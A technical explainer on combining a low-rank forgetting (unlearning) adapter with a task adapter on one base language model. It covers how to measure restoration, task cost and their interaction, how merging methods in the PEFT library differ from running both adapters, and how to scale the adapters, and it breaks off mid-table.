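# Running a forgetting adapter together with a task adapter on one base model

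## The two adapters and the four measurements that compare them

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long and expensive run over a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model for particular jobs by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Machine unlearning is meant to remove something the model has already learned, such as a private person's details or the text of a copyrighted book, without the cost of a new pretraining run.

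A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights that sits beside a model's original ones. It can serve as a task adapter, which gives the model a skill, a style or knowledge of a domain, or as a forgetting adapter, which suppresses chosen knowledge or behaviour. Neither changes the pretrained weights, so an operator can load both onto one base model and run them together. The task adapter may then bring back the suppressed knowledge, and the forgetting adapter may make the model worse at the task. Determining the size of each effect takes four measurements and, ideally, a further model for comparison.

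### The frozen base and the low-rank update

A language model consists largely of layers that multiply an input vector x by a matrix of weights, W₀. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every such matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W₀ and adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

h = W₀x + sBAx

This has the same effect as replacing the weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + sBA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The adapter's rank, r, is far smaller than d or k. The update depends on at most r directions of the input and changes the output along at most r directions, and the coefficient s scales the update. Hu and colleagues set s to α/r, where α is a constant the developer picks. They start B at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing before training.

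A rank-16 adapter for a square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 131,000 numbers, less than one percent of the roughly 16.8 million in the matrix itself. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two of the matrices in each attention layer. They calculate that a hundred adapted versions take up about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

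One base model can therefore have many descendants, which are models made from it by further training. Here a descendant is usually the base plus a task adapter. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to swap adapters while keeping the same base among the method's main advantages.

### Training a forgetting adapter

Unlearning starts by dividing the data into two sets. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds those on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) formally defines the retain set as all the training data outside the forget set. This is workable on a small benchmark such as TOFU, a widely used set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors. Its smallest split marks 40 pairs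 for forgetting and keeps 3,960.

Most training recipes combine a loss that damages performance on the forget set with one that protects the retain set. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, do this with adapters on all seven weight matrices of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Take three quick gradient steps on retain examples with the ordinary next-token loss. These repair damage from the previous cycle.
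2. Compute a forget loss. For each token of a forget example the loss is max(0, τ log V − H), where V is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. With τ at 0.7, the loss pushes a prediction towards uncertainty until its entropy reaches 70 percent of the maximum, and then the push stops entirely.
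3. Measure the loss on a fresh batch of retain examples and subtract a fixed budget. Call the difference v. One slower step then lowers the forget loss plus λv + (ρ/2)max(0, v)², so that overspending the budget costs extra.
4. Adjust λ, the weight on retention. It rises after a violation and comes down at only a tenth of that rate afterwards.

The protective half matters. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues switched off the budget penalty in a test on the Harry Potter books, the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 0.658 to 0.092. Training all the weights instead of an adapter lowered it to 0.306. These are single runs, but the gaps are wide. The result for training all the weights also suggests that low rank itself offers protection, since it limits the changes a destructive update can make.

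*LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies almost entirely on the adapter's low rank to preserve general ability. It uses no retain loss. It trains the adapter on questions paired with answers that contradict the fact to be forgotten, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", and minimises −log P(y⁻ | x), where x is the question and y⁻ the false answer. This makes the false answer more likely and the true answer less likely as a result, although the paper describes it as making y⁻ less likely. The other safeguard is early stopping, with a tolerance of half a percentage point for lost general ability. On four benchmarks the adapted models kept between 93.7 and 95.6 percent of their original general performance, a bigger loss than that tolerance would suggest.

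Two forgetting adapters can get the same low score in different ways. BLADE's adapter leaves the model uncertain, sometimes so much that it outputs strings that are not language, while LUNE's trains it to give a different answer. A task adapter that disturbs BLADE's might bring the old answer back, while one that disturbs LUNE's would have to make the old answer more likely than the new one to do the same. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to read the outputs as well as the accuracy. The adapters also differ in scale. Both papers use rank 16 on models with seven billion weights, but BLADE's α of 32 gives s = 2 and LUNE's α of 16 gives s = 1. How strongly to apply each adapter when two run together is a separate question.

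### One forgetting adapter for many descendants

If the base model contains unwanted knowledge, every model derived from it may inherit that knowledge. The operator can either unlearn it in each derived model separately or train one forgetting adapter on the base model and load it alongside every task adapter.

*MAAT* (2026) is an example of the separate route. Its procedure starts with an adapter that has already been fine-tuned, raises the loss on forget examples, prunes and subtracts parts of the adapter's update, and ends with a repair phase. This makes sense when the knowledge came from the adapter's own training data, but removing knowledge in the base model this way requires a new run for every descendant. BLADE took about 43 minutes on one H100 graphics processor for each of two forgetting jobs on a seven-billion-weight model. At that rate, separate runs for a hundred descendants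 would take about three days, compared with 43 minutes for one shared adapter. The separate runs would also require access to each descendant and suitable retain data for it.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues point out that disabling a separate adapter restores the original model, which simplifies rollback and later forgetting requests. But W₀ still holds whatever it held before, and the adapter only counteracts it, so another adapter might undo the forgetting.

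Nothing in the training recipe guards against that. Training computes both the forget loss and the retain loss on the base model with only the forgetting adapter attached. Neither BLADE's experiments nor LUNE's add a separately trained task adapter afterwards, so their scores describe only how well a forgetting adapter works alone. Whether it still works alongside a task adapter has to be measured separately.

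### The four-way comparison

The measurement needs four configurations: the base model alone, the base with the forgetting adapter, the base with the task adapter, and the base with both. Each is tested on the same two sets of questions, one on the forgotten material and one on the task. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Configuration (invented numbers) | Correct on forgotten questions | Correct on task questions |
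|---|---:|---:|
| Base alone | 80 | 40 |
| Base + forgetting adapter | 12 | 37 |
| Base + task adapter | 82 | 70 |
| Base + both | 35 | 62 |

*Restoration* is the increase in forgotten behaviour from adding the task adapter to a model that already has the forgetting adapter. Here it is 35 − 12 = 23 points. *Task cost* is the drop in task performance from adding the forgetting adapter to a model that already has the task adapter. Here it is 70 − 62 = 8 points.

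Those two figures are what an operator cares about, but neither shows whether the adapters interfere with each other. The task adapter might raise scores on the forgotten questions by the same amount on any model, perhaps because it makes answers tidier. The interaction term separates this out:

interaction = both − forgetting alone − task alone + base

On the forgotten questions, that gives 35 − 12 − 82 + 80 = 21. The task adapter added only 2 points on the plain base, so if the two effects had simply added up, the model with both adapters would have scored 14 instead of 35. The restoration of 23 points therefore consists of 2 points that the task adapter adds on its own and 21 that appear only when it is combined with the forgetting adapter.

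On the task questions, the term is 62 − 37 − 70 + 40 = −5. The forgetting adapter lowers the base model's score by 3 points, from 40 to 37. With the task adapter also loaded, the forgetting adapter lowers the score by 8 points, from 70 to 62, so the combination accounts for the other 5. A developer could try to reduce the 3-point loss by training the forgetting adapter with better retain data. The 5-point loss depends on the pairing and might not occur with a different task adapter.

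Percentages are bounded at 0 and 100, so a non-zero interaction can come from the scale rather than the adapters. Redoing the calculation in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, stretches the ends of the scale. This moves the no-interaction prediction for the forgotten questions only from 14 to about 13.4 percent, so the conclusion doesn't change. Sampling error is a bigger concern. With 200 questions in each set, the standard error of the interaction is about 6 points on the forgotten questions and 7 on the task if the four scores are treated as independent. The 21-point interaction on the forgotten questions would still be distinguishable from zero, but the 5-point interaction on the task would not. Asking all four configurations the same questions usually reduces the error, because a hard question tends to be hard for all of them.

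In the closest published precedent, *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) combined unlearning, single-fact editing and compression in 417 different pairings, applying one change after the other. They measured how well the first change had worked before and after applying the second. For a forgetting adapter followed by a task adapter, the difference between those two measurements is restoration. They also compared the results with the order reversed, but their metrics do not subtract the second change's effect on an untouched model, so they contain no interaction term of the kind above. Their unlearning test is multiple-choice with four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge scores about 25 percent. The 12 in the invented example is for a test with free-answer questions.

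### Why the reference is a retrained model

The score on forgotten questions should usually be above zero. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* and *LUNE* both define success as behaving like a model trained only on the retain set. Such a model still answers some of these questions correctly, because it can guess from their wording or from similar records in the retain set.

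BLADE's results include models retrained in this way. In a privacy test, accuracy on the forget set was 0.940 before unlearning and 0.643 for the retrained model. On TOFU's smallest split, the retrained model gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.166, and the model with BLADE's adapter gave them 0.002. If a task adapter then raised 0.002 to 0.166, the increase would count as restoration in the four-way comparison, although the model would only be giving those answers the same probability as a model that never saw the data.

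Toufikuzzaman and colleagues give their retrained models no further task training, but the definition extends easily enough to a descendant. The developer would retrain the base without the forget set, then train a new task adapter on it with the same task data and settings. The task data may teach the forgotten content. For example, the forget set might contain a hospital's old dosing guideline, and the task adapter might learn from clinical notes that quote the guideline at length. A model whose base was trained without the guideline would still learn it from the notes, so the forgetting adapter hasn't failed, or at least not at the job its developer gave it.

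In the invented example, the stacked pair scores 35 percent. If the retrained model with its new task adapter scores 30 on the same questions, the pair is only 5 points above the reference, and most of the 23 restored points probably reflect fresh learning. If it scores 11, the task data taught almost none of the forgotten material, and about 24 points come from old knowledge that had been suppressed. The four measurements are identical in both cases. The reference also changes how to interpret the drop in task performance. Some tasks draw on the forgotten material, and if the retrained model reaches only 66 on such a task, then 4 of the 8 lost points come from lacking that knowledge, whatever method removed it.

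This reference is impractical for a large base model because it requires a new pretraining run, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Benchmarks such as TOFU get around this problem by briefly fine-tuning a model on invented facts, a step that takes little compute to repeat without the forget set. The "base" is then the model that has learned the invented facts, and results may not carry over to knowledge learned from thousands of scattered documents in pretraining. When no retrained model exists, a developer can search the task data for the forgotten content, retrain the task adapter without those examples, and measure how much the restoration decreases.

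## How two low-rank updates add up inside the model

When both adapters are active, each layer that carries them adds two updates to the output of its frozen weights. Within one layer, this sum is exact and easy to calculate. The behaviour of the whole model is harder to predict, because the outputs of later layers are not proportional to their inputs. Some tools for combining adapters compute a different sum from the one the running model uses.

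### The stacked layer

Let the forgetting adapter have matrices B_F and A_F, rank r_F and scaling coefficient s_F, and let the task adapter have B_T, A_T, r_T and s_T. Both read the same input x, so the layer computes

h = W₀x + s_F·B_F·A_F·x + s_T·B_T·A_T·x

The order of loading doesn't affect this sum. If only one adapter covers a given weight matrix, the other's term is zero there. The formula holds for ordinary LoRA but not for variants such as DoRA, which also rescale the weight matrix.

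An operator can store the pair as a single adapter without changing the result, by stacking A_F on top of A_T and placing s_F·B_F to the left of s_T·B_T. In the product of these two larger matrices, each adapter's B columns multiply only its own A rows. The product is therefore s_F·B_F·A_F + s_T·B_T·A_T, the same sum as above, and the new adapter has rank r_F + r_T. *LoRA Soups* uses this kind of concatenation, with tuned weights, to combine skills such as mathematics and coding in one language model.

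A two-dimensional example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose W₀ is the identity matrix, so the base layer returns its input unchanged. The forgotten input is (1, 0), and the first coordinate of the output carries the forgotten fact. Each adapter has rank 1 and a scaling coefficient of 1, so one vector b and one vector a describe it:

- The forgetting adapter has b = (−1, 0) and a = (1, 0).
- The task adapter has b = (0.5, 1) and a = (0.6, 0.8).

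On the forgotten input, the forgetting adapter's a gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, so its update is (−1, 0). With this adapter alone, the output is (0, 0) and the fact is gone. The task adapter's a gives 0.6, so its update is 0.6 × (0.5, 1) = (0.3, 0.6). With both active, the output is (1, 0) + (−1, 0) + (0.3, 0.6) = (0.3, 0.6). The task adapter has put back 0.3 of the fact, even if its training never involved that fact, because its a vector happens to have a nonzero dot product with the forgotten input and its b vector has a nonzero value in the coordinate that holds the fact.

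### Adding the factors separately

Another way to combine two adapters is to add the two A matrices together, add the two B matrices together, and multiply the results. With all coefficients at 1, this gives

(B_F + B_T)(A_F + A_T) = B_F·A_F + B_T·A_T + B_F·A_T + B_T·A_F

The last two products are cross terms that neither adapter contains. In B_F·A_T, inputs meant to trigger the task adapter produce the forgetting adapter's output, and in B_T·A_F, inputs meant to trigger the forgetting adapter produce the task adapter's output. In the example, the cross terms add (−0.6, 0) and (0.5, 1), which moves the combined output from (0.3, 0.6) to (0.2, 1.6).

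The cross terms also depend on an arbitrary detail of how each adapter is stored. Reversing the signs of both b and a in the forgetting adapter leaves their product, and so the adapter's behaviour, unchanged. But it reverses the sign of the cross terms, and adding the factors separately now gives (0.4, −0.4). The same two adapters can therefore produce different combined models, depending on which equivalent factorisation training reached. The stacked layer avoids this problem because it uses only the products.

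*Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines adapters this way, adding their factors separately with a weight of λ on one adapter and 1 − λ on the other. Multiplying the weighted factors gives the first adapter's update a weight of λ², the second's (1 − λ)², and each cross term λ(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, each update keeps only a quarter of its strength. In the two-dimensional example, the output becomes (0.8, 0.4), and most of the forgetting is lost.

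Even so, the method worked reasonably well in their experiments, which combined task adapters with one another. On the language model T5-base, an adapter for the textual-inference dataset RTE scored 81.2 percent on its own task, and one for the larger MNLI dataset scored 86.8. The combined adapter scored 78.7 on RTE and 86.3 on MNLI.

A shared starting point probably explains part of this. Zhang and colleagues usually started both adapters from the same random A. If A stayed the same throughout training, the weighted combination would reduce to λB₁A + (1 − λ)B₂A, the ordinary weighted average of the two updates, and the cross terms would do no harm. Training does change A, so the match is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by merging pairs of adapters trained on different subsets of the same task. On the six tasks they scored by accuracy, the merged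 adapter beat the average of its two parents by 1.65 points with a shared start and by 1.18 points with different starts. The difference is small, and different starts did better on two of the six tasks. But the two adapters in each pair had learned the same task, so their cross terms may have done little harm. A forgetting adapter and a task adapter usually come from different developers and have different starting points and opposed purposes, so these results are weak evidence about how such a pair would combine.

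### What the PEFT library computes

PEFT is Hugging Face's library for training and running adapters. The reference page for version 0.20.0 lists eleven combination types for the function that combines LoRA adapters. Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* explains which types operate on the separate LoRA matrices and which on their products.

| Combination type | What it does | Same as running both adapters? |
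|---|---|---|
| cat | Concatenates the factors | Yes |
| svd (the default) | Adds the products, then approximates the sum at a chosen rank | Only if the rank is high enough |
| linear | Adds the A matrices and the B matrices separately; requires equal ranks | No, it creates cross terms |
| ties, dare_linear, dare_ties, magnitude_prune | Prune the factors, then combine them separately | No |
| ties_svd, dare_linear_svd, dare_ties_svd, magnitude_prune_svd | Prune the products, combine them, then approximate the result | No |

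The pruning methods aim to reduce conflicts between adapters. According to Hugging Face's *Model merging*, TIES removes small values, chooses one sign for each position and averages the values that agree with it, while DARE drops values at random and enlarges the rest. TIES has the sign problem described above when it is applied to the factors, because the sign of an entry in A means nothing without the matching entry in B.

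PEFT's default method uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into independent directions and ranks them by size, so that a program can keep the largest and discard the rest. Unless the user asks for more, PEFT keeps only as many directions as the larger adapter has. The sum of two rank-16 adapters can have rank 32, in which case the default discards half of its directions. In the two-dimensional example, it would keep one direction out of two. That direction accounts for 62 percent of the sum's squared size, but the output on the forgotten input becomes about (0.81, 0.73), so the fact has mostly returned. Real adapters may lose much less, since their smallest directions often contribute little. But SVD selects directions by size, and a small direction may be the one that suppresses the fact. Setting the rank to r_F + r_T avoids the loss.

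Defaults differ between libraries too. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* lists adding the factors separately as its default for LoRA. An operator who measures restoration on a combined adapter but serves the two adapters side by side may therefore have tested a different model from the one in service. Hugging Face recommends trying `cat` first because it usually gives good results, but warns that its output grows large when it combines many adapters. Size is rarely a reason to avoid it with only two.

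### Why behaviour does not add

Suppose first that the model's score for the forgotten fact is the first coordinate of the output. The base model scores 1. It scores 0 with the forgetting adapter alone, 1.3 with the task adapter alone, and 0.3 with the exact sum of the two. The interaction term is 0.3 − 0 − 1.3 + 1 = 0. The task adapter adds 0.3 whether or not the forgetting adapter is present, so it restores part of the score without any interaction between the two.

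Now suppose the model states the fact whenever the first coordinate is above 0.25, and otherwise does not.

| Configuration | Output on the forgotten input | Does the model state the fact? |
|---|---:|---|
| Base alone | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Base + forgetting adapter | (0, 0) | No |
| Base + task adapter | (1.3, 0.6) | Yes |
| Both, exact sum | (0.3, 0.6) | Yes |
| Both, factors added separately | (0.2, 1.6) | No |
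| Both, exact sum cut to rank 1 | (0.81, 0.73) | Yes |

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the interaction for the exact sum is 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1, the largest value that restoration alone could produce. The base model states the fact with or without the task adapter, but adding the task adapter to the forgetting adapter completely reverses the forgetting. A test on the separately added factors would not have detected this, because in that case the first coordinate stays just below the threshold.

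Language models have this kind of threshold at their output. When a model always picks the most probable next token, a small change in the scores can change the first word of its answer, and the rest usually follows from that word. Two forgetting adapters may therefore do equally well on an accuracy test even if one leaves the correct answer just behind the top answer and the other leaves it far behind. A much smaller change from a task adapter will undo the forgetting in the first case. This difference can be seen by measuring the probability of the correct answer.

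Softer nonlinearities inside the network can produce a positive or negative interaction. Suppose a neuron outputs the first coordinate minus 0.25, or zero if the result is negative. Its output is 0.75 for the base model, 0 with the forgetting adapter, 1.05 with the task adapter and 0.05 with both. The interaction is 0.05 − 0 − 1.05 + 0.75 = −0.25. The task adapter adds 0.30 to the output on the base model but only 0.05 after forgetting, because the other 0.25 is used to bring the coordinate back up to the threshold.

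### Depth and attention

Two adapters can interact even in a network without thresholds, as long as it has more than one layer. Consider two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂. The forgetting adapter adds F₁ and F₂ to them, and the task adapter adds T₁ and T₂, with scaling included. The output with both adapters is

(W₂ + F₂ + T₂)(W₁ + F₁ + T₁)x

Subtracting the outputs with each adapter alone and adding back the base output leaves

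F₂T₁x + T₂F₁x

These products resemble the cross terms from separate addition, but they arise from running the adapters correctly. In F₂T₁x, the task adapter changes the first layer's output, and the forgetting adapter in the second layer responds to that change. The forgetting adapter was not trained on such inputs, so its suppression may be weaker or stronger than intended, or affect the wrong output. This interaction occurs even when the task adapter modifies only the first layer and the forgetting adapter only the second.

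An attention layer also multiplies a query vector from one token with a key vector from another to score how much the first token should draw on the second. If the forgetting adapter changes the query and the task adapter changes the key, the score includes the product of their changes. A softmax function, which is also nonlinear, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

For example, suppose a token can attend to either of two others, one of which carries the forgotten fact. In the base model, the score of the token carrying the fact is 2 higher than the other's, which gives it 88 percent of the attention. The forgetting adapter alone lowers this difference by 6, reducing the share to 2 percent. The task adapter alone raises the difference by 3, increasing the share to 99 percent. With both adapters, the difference is −1 and the share is 27 percent. The task adapter therefore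 adds 11 percentage points without the forgetting adapter and 25 with it, an interaction of 14 points even though the changes in score add exactly. The interaction would be zero on the log-odds scale, but the next layer receives information in proportion to the attention weights, so the 14-point interaction affects what that layer receives.

*Multi LoRA Meets Vision* (Kesim and Helli, 2024) illustrates how large such effects can be in a real network. Kesim and Helli trained six task adapters on one vision transformer, an image model built from attention layers, and combined them in pairs by concatenation. Each task had its own small output network. On its own, an adapter for classifying people's ages scored 73.7 on F1, a measure of classification quality that runs here from 0 to 100. The score stayed at 73.7 when the adapter was combined with one for classifying galaxies, but fell to 7.6,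 below the level of random guessing, when it was combined with one for locating facial landmarks. These figures are for rank 16, and the pattern was the same at rank 64.

In another pairing, an adapter that predicted age as a number, trained on the same photographs, reduced the age classifier's score to 21.3, which suggests that adapters for similar material interfere more. But the landmark adapter also lowered galaxy classification from 76.3 to 58.3, and galaxies have nothing in common with faces, so similarity does not seem to explain all of the interference. Kesim and Helli suggest that the landmark task's large output, 98 points with two coordinates each, may let its adapter dominate the others, but they did not test this separately. None of their adapters was for forgetting, so the results show only that adding the weights exactly does not guarantee that the adapters' behaviour will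 survive.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the condition under which two updates can share a model without disturbing each other. They studied task arithmetic, the practice of adding or subtracting the weight changes that come from fine-tuning. Let θ₀ stand for all the pretrained weights, and let τ_F and τ_T be the full weight changes from the two adapters. Let D_F be the set of inputs about the forgotten material and D_T the set of task inputs, with no overlap between them. For this pair, the model f is *weight disentangled* if

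f(x; θ₀ + α_F·τ_F + α_T·τ_T) = g_F(x; α_F·τ_F) + g_T(x; α_T·τ_T) + g₀(x)

where g_F is zero for every input outside D_F, g_T is zero for every input outside D_T, and g₀ is zero inside both sets. The coefficients α set the strength of each update, and α = 1 applies it at the strength used in training. In practical terms, the model with both adapters must answer forgotten questions as it would with the forgetting adapter alone, task questions as it would with the task adapter alone, and everything else as the base model would. Restoration and task cost are then both zero.

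Disentanglement is a stricter requirement than zero interaction. In the linear version of the two-dimensional example, the effects add perfectly, but the task adapter still changes the output on a forgotten input, so the model is not disentangled. The definition also assumes that the two sets of inputs are separate. If the task data contain quotations from the guideline that the forgetting adapter suppresses, some inputs belong to both sets, and the definition does not cover them.

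To measure departures from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use the *disentanglement error*. For this pair it is

ξ(α_F, α_T) = P_F(answer with forgetting alone ≠ answer with both) + P_T(answer with task alone ≠ answer with both)

where P_F is the proportion of inputs drawn from D_F, and P_T the proportion drawn from D_T. Since accuracy cannot change by more than the share of answers that change, restoration can be no larger than the first term, and task cost no larger than the second. A pair with 23 points of restoration and 8 points of task cost must have an error of at least 0.31. The error can also be high when restoration is zero, for instance if the task adapter replaces one wrong answer with another. It includes no term for inputs outside both sets, so a developer who wants to protect the retain set has to measure that separately.

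Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed this error for pairs of image-classification tasks on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They had fully fine-tuned it, without low-rank adapters. The error was low in a small region around the pretrained weights and rose once both coefficients went above 1. A second-order approximation suggests why. For small updates, the interaction in the model's scores is roughly τ_Fᵀ·H·τ_T, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the weights, so halving both updates halves their separate effects but cuts the interaction to about a quarter.

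They then replaced the network with its first-order approximation around θ₀, in which the scores change in proportion to the change in the weights. This linearised model had low error over a wider region. When they added the updates for eight tasks to the smallest CLIP model they tested, the ordinary network kept on average 76.5 percent of the accuracy it had with each task's update alone, and the linearised one kept 81.9 percent. But the linearised network's average accuracy was lower, at 57.1 percent against 71.4, because it was worse at the individual tasks. When they trained the linearised model from the start, its average accuracy rose to 76.5 percent and it kept 85.4 percent of its single-task accuracy. So nonlinearity increases interference, but removing it after training lowers accuracy on the individual tasks too much. Pretraining also matters, since they found no disentanglement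 in randomly initialised networks.

Later papers have narrowed down where the interference arises. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) found lower error on CLIP when fine-tuning changed only the attention modules. It also found that the error in the model's internal representations stayed fairly small even above α = 1, while the error in the final classifications did not. This fits the threshold example, in which a modest internal change completely changes the answer. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) added a regulariser, an extra training penalty, to linearised fine-tuning and brought the error close to zero when both coefficients were equal.

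All of this evidence comes from image classifiers that learned two or more ordinary tasks. A forgetting adapter may behave differently, because it often has to make the model forget one fact but keep closely related ones, whereas two image datasets tend to look quite different from each other. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization* is closer to the technical setting, since it linearises only the adapter modules, such as LoRA, before adding them. However, the developer has to choose this method before training, so it can't help with ordinary task adapters already trained on the base model.

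## How strongly each adapter should be applied

The examples so far used a scaling coefficient of 1 for both adapters. Real adapters come with different coefficients, which their developers chose independently, and an operator can change either one without retraining. A sensible value depends partly on how the developer made the forgetting adapter.

### Three numbers behind the strength of an adapter

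The coefficient s in the stacked layer is usually a product of two numbers. One is α/r, which the developer fixes before training. The other is a weight w that the operator sets at inference, typically 1.0 unless someone changes it. The layer then adds

w · (α/r) · BAx

The size of BA also matters. Training determines it, and you can't infer it from the adapter's settings. A common measure is the Frobenius norm ‖BA‖, the square root of the sum of BA's squared entries. The numbers below are invented.

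| | Forgetting adapter | Task adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight w set by the operator | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| α | 32 | 16 |
| Rank r | 16 | 32 |
| α/r | 2 | 0.5 |
| ‖BA‖ after training | 3 | 4 |
| Size of the update, w · (α/r) · ‖BA‖ | 6 | 2 |

Both adapters run at strength 1.0, but the forgetting adapter's update is three times as large as the task adapter's. Its α is twice as large, and its α/r is four times as large. Even α/r doesn't determine the update's size by itself, because a developer could double every entry of B, halve α and have exactly the same adapter.

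The size of an adapter's update is still only a rough guide to its effect. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, the task adapter's update has a norm of about 1.12 and the forgetting adapter's update has a norm of 1. But on the forgotten input, the task adapter moves the coordinate that holds the fact by 0.3, while the forgetting adapter moves it by 1.

Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026) make this point more generally in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*. They split adapters into rank-1 pieces, each the product of one column of B and the matching row of A, and scale piece k by a coefficient φ_k. For small changes, the task losses change by Jφ, where each entry of the matrix J is the sensitivity of one task's loss to one piece. The size of this change lies between σ_min‖φ‖ and σ_max‖φ‖, where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of J. When they measured J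 on merged task adapters, the two values were far apart across layers and modules. A few directions accounted for most of the response, so two updates of equal size could have very different effects. An operator can therefore use norms to choose a starting point, but needs test scores to determine how strong an adapter's effect is.

### Subtracting an adapter and training one to forget

BLADE and LUNE train their adapters directly to suppress the forget set. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists other direct methods, such as gradient ascent, which raises the loss on unwanted text, and training against a teacher model that guides the forgetting. The alternative is negation. A developer trains an ordinary adapter on the unwanted data, so that the model gets better at producing it, and then subtracts the update:

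W₀ − λ · (α/r) · BA

Subtracting an adapter requires reversing the sign of B or A, but not both, since (−B)(−A) = BA. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with an adapter trained on toxic comments. Reversing the signs of both matrices left its toxicity score unchanged at 0.43.

A weight of w = 1 means different things for the two kinds of adapter. For a directly trained forgetting adapter, it is the strength at which the developer checked both the forget loss and the retain loss. Suppose the correct answer's score minus its closest rival's, m, is 4 in the base model and −1 with this adapter at w = 1. If m changes in proportion to the weight, then m = 4 − 5w, and the correct answer scores highest again once w drops below 0.8. Above w = 1, the adapter changes the model more than it did when the retain loss was checked. A weight of 1.5 may take the model well past the point at which BLADE's forget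 loss stops driving further forgetting.

Now suppose the developer trains an adapter on the same fact in order to subtract it. The base model already knows the fact, so training only raises m from 4 to 6. Subtraction gives m = 4 − 2λ. At λ = 1 the model still answers correctly, and λ has to exceed 2 before the rival wins. Setting λ = 1 moves the weights as far from the base as training did, but in the opposite direction. Training never evaluated the model with the adapter subtracted, so no value of λ is a natural default and the developer has to search for one.

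### Early results from subtraction

Zhang and colleagues ran the best-known early test on adapters in 2023. They trained a rank-8 adapter for GPT-2 large on 32,464 online comments rated highly toxic, then subtracted it from the base model. They sampled 1,000 continuations of a provocative opening phrase and scored their toxicity. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

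| Model | Coefficient | Mean toxicity | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 large | – | 0.10 | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| Toxic adapter added | 1 | 0.43 | 34.3% | 17.00 |
| Toxic adapter subtracted | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 16.67 |
| Fully fine-tuned toxic update subtracted | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.0% | 16.94 |

They tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the largest one that changed perplexity by no more than 0.5. Full fine-tuning reached that limit at a coefficient of 0.5. The adapter's coefficient of 1 was the largest they tried, and it changed perplexity by less than half the limit, so a larger one might also have passed. The scores also don't show whether the model lost the ability to write toxic text or just became less likely to do so after this one phrase.

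In a second experiment, they subtracted toxicity from Alpaca-LoRA, a task adapter that makes the language model LLaMA follow instructions. They trained the adapter further on 26,792 instructions paired with toxic replies, then subtracted 0.4 times the resulting change from the original adapter. On 100 instructions that invited toxicity, the share of toxic replies fell from 20 to 6 percent. On 100 ordinary instructions, a helpfulness score given by GPT-4 fell from 7.87 to 7.63 out of 10, and human raters preferred the original 31 percent of the time and the detoxified version 27 percent. These results come close to measuring how much the subtraction harms task performance, and the harm looks small. But the toxic change came from training this particular adapted model, so an operator can't use the result to predict what would happen with a forgetting adapter trained on the base model and shared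 among many adapted models.

An adapter trained on unwanted text also learns useful things, such as grammar, and subtracting the adapter removes those too. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) therefore tried to extract only the harmful part of one LLaMA adapter before subtracting a multiple of that part from a second, "expert" adapter. The problem also appeared in *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026), which used plain subtraction as a baseline for image classifiers that had to forget five of the hundred classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset. When applied to a pretrained network, subtraction cut accuracy on the forgotten classes to 2.3 percent on average, but left test accuracy at 72.8 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for retrained models. The paper's own method, which builds the vector to be subtracted so that it has little effect on retained inputs, reached 79.3 percent.

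Tang and colleagues also bound the damage. In a single layer, the mean squared change on retained inputs is at most the square of the coefficient times a constant that depends on the vector. Doubling the coefficient quadruples this bound, so it helps to use the smallest coefficient that produces enough forgetting.

### When adding or subtracting provably works

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, worked out which coefficients succeed in a simplified setting. Their model is a one-layer transformer with one attention head, and each task is a yes-or-no classification. Some tokens in each input match the task's pattern μ, some match its opposite −μ, and the rest are irrelevant. The label depends on whether μ or −μ appears more often.

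The merged model is

Ψ = Ψ₀ + Δ₁ + λΔ₂

where Ψ₀ is the starting model, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the weight changes from fine-tuning on tasks 1 and 2, and λ is the coefficient to choose. The answer depends on ρ, the dot product of the two tasks' patterns, which runs from −1 to 1. (Li and colleagues call it α, but it has nothing to do with the α in LoRA.)

| Relation between the tasks | To perform well on both | To fail task 2 and keep task 1 |
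|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, ρ = 0 | λ of about 1 or more | λ of 0 or less |
| Aligned, ρ > 0 | λ of about 1 − ρ or more | A small λ of 0 or more, and only if ρ is not too close to 1 |
| Opposed, ρ < 0 | No λ works | A negative λ, down to a limit of order −1/ρ² |

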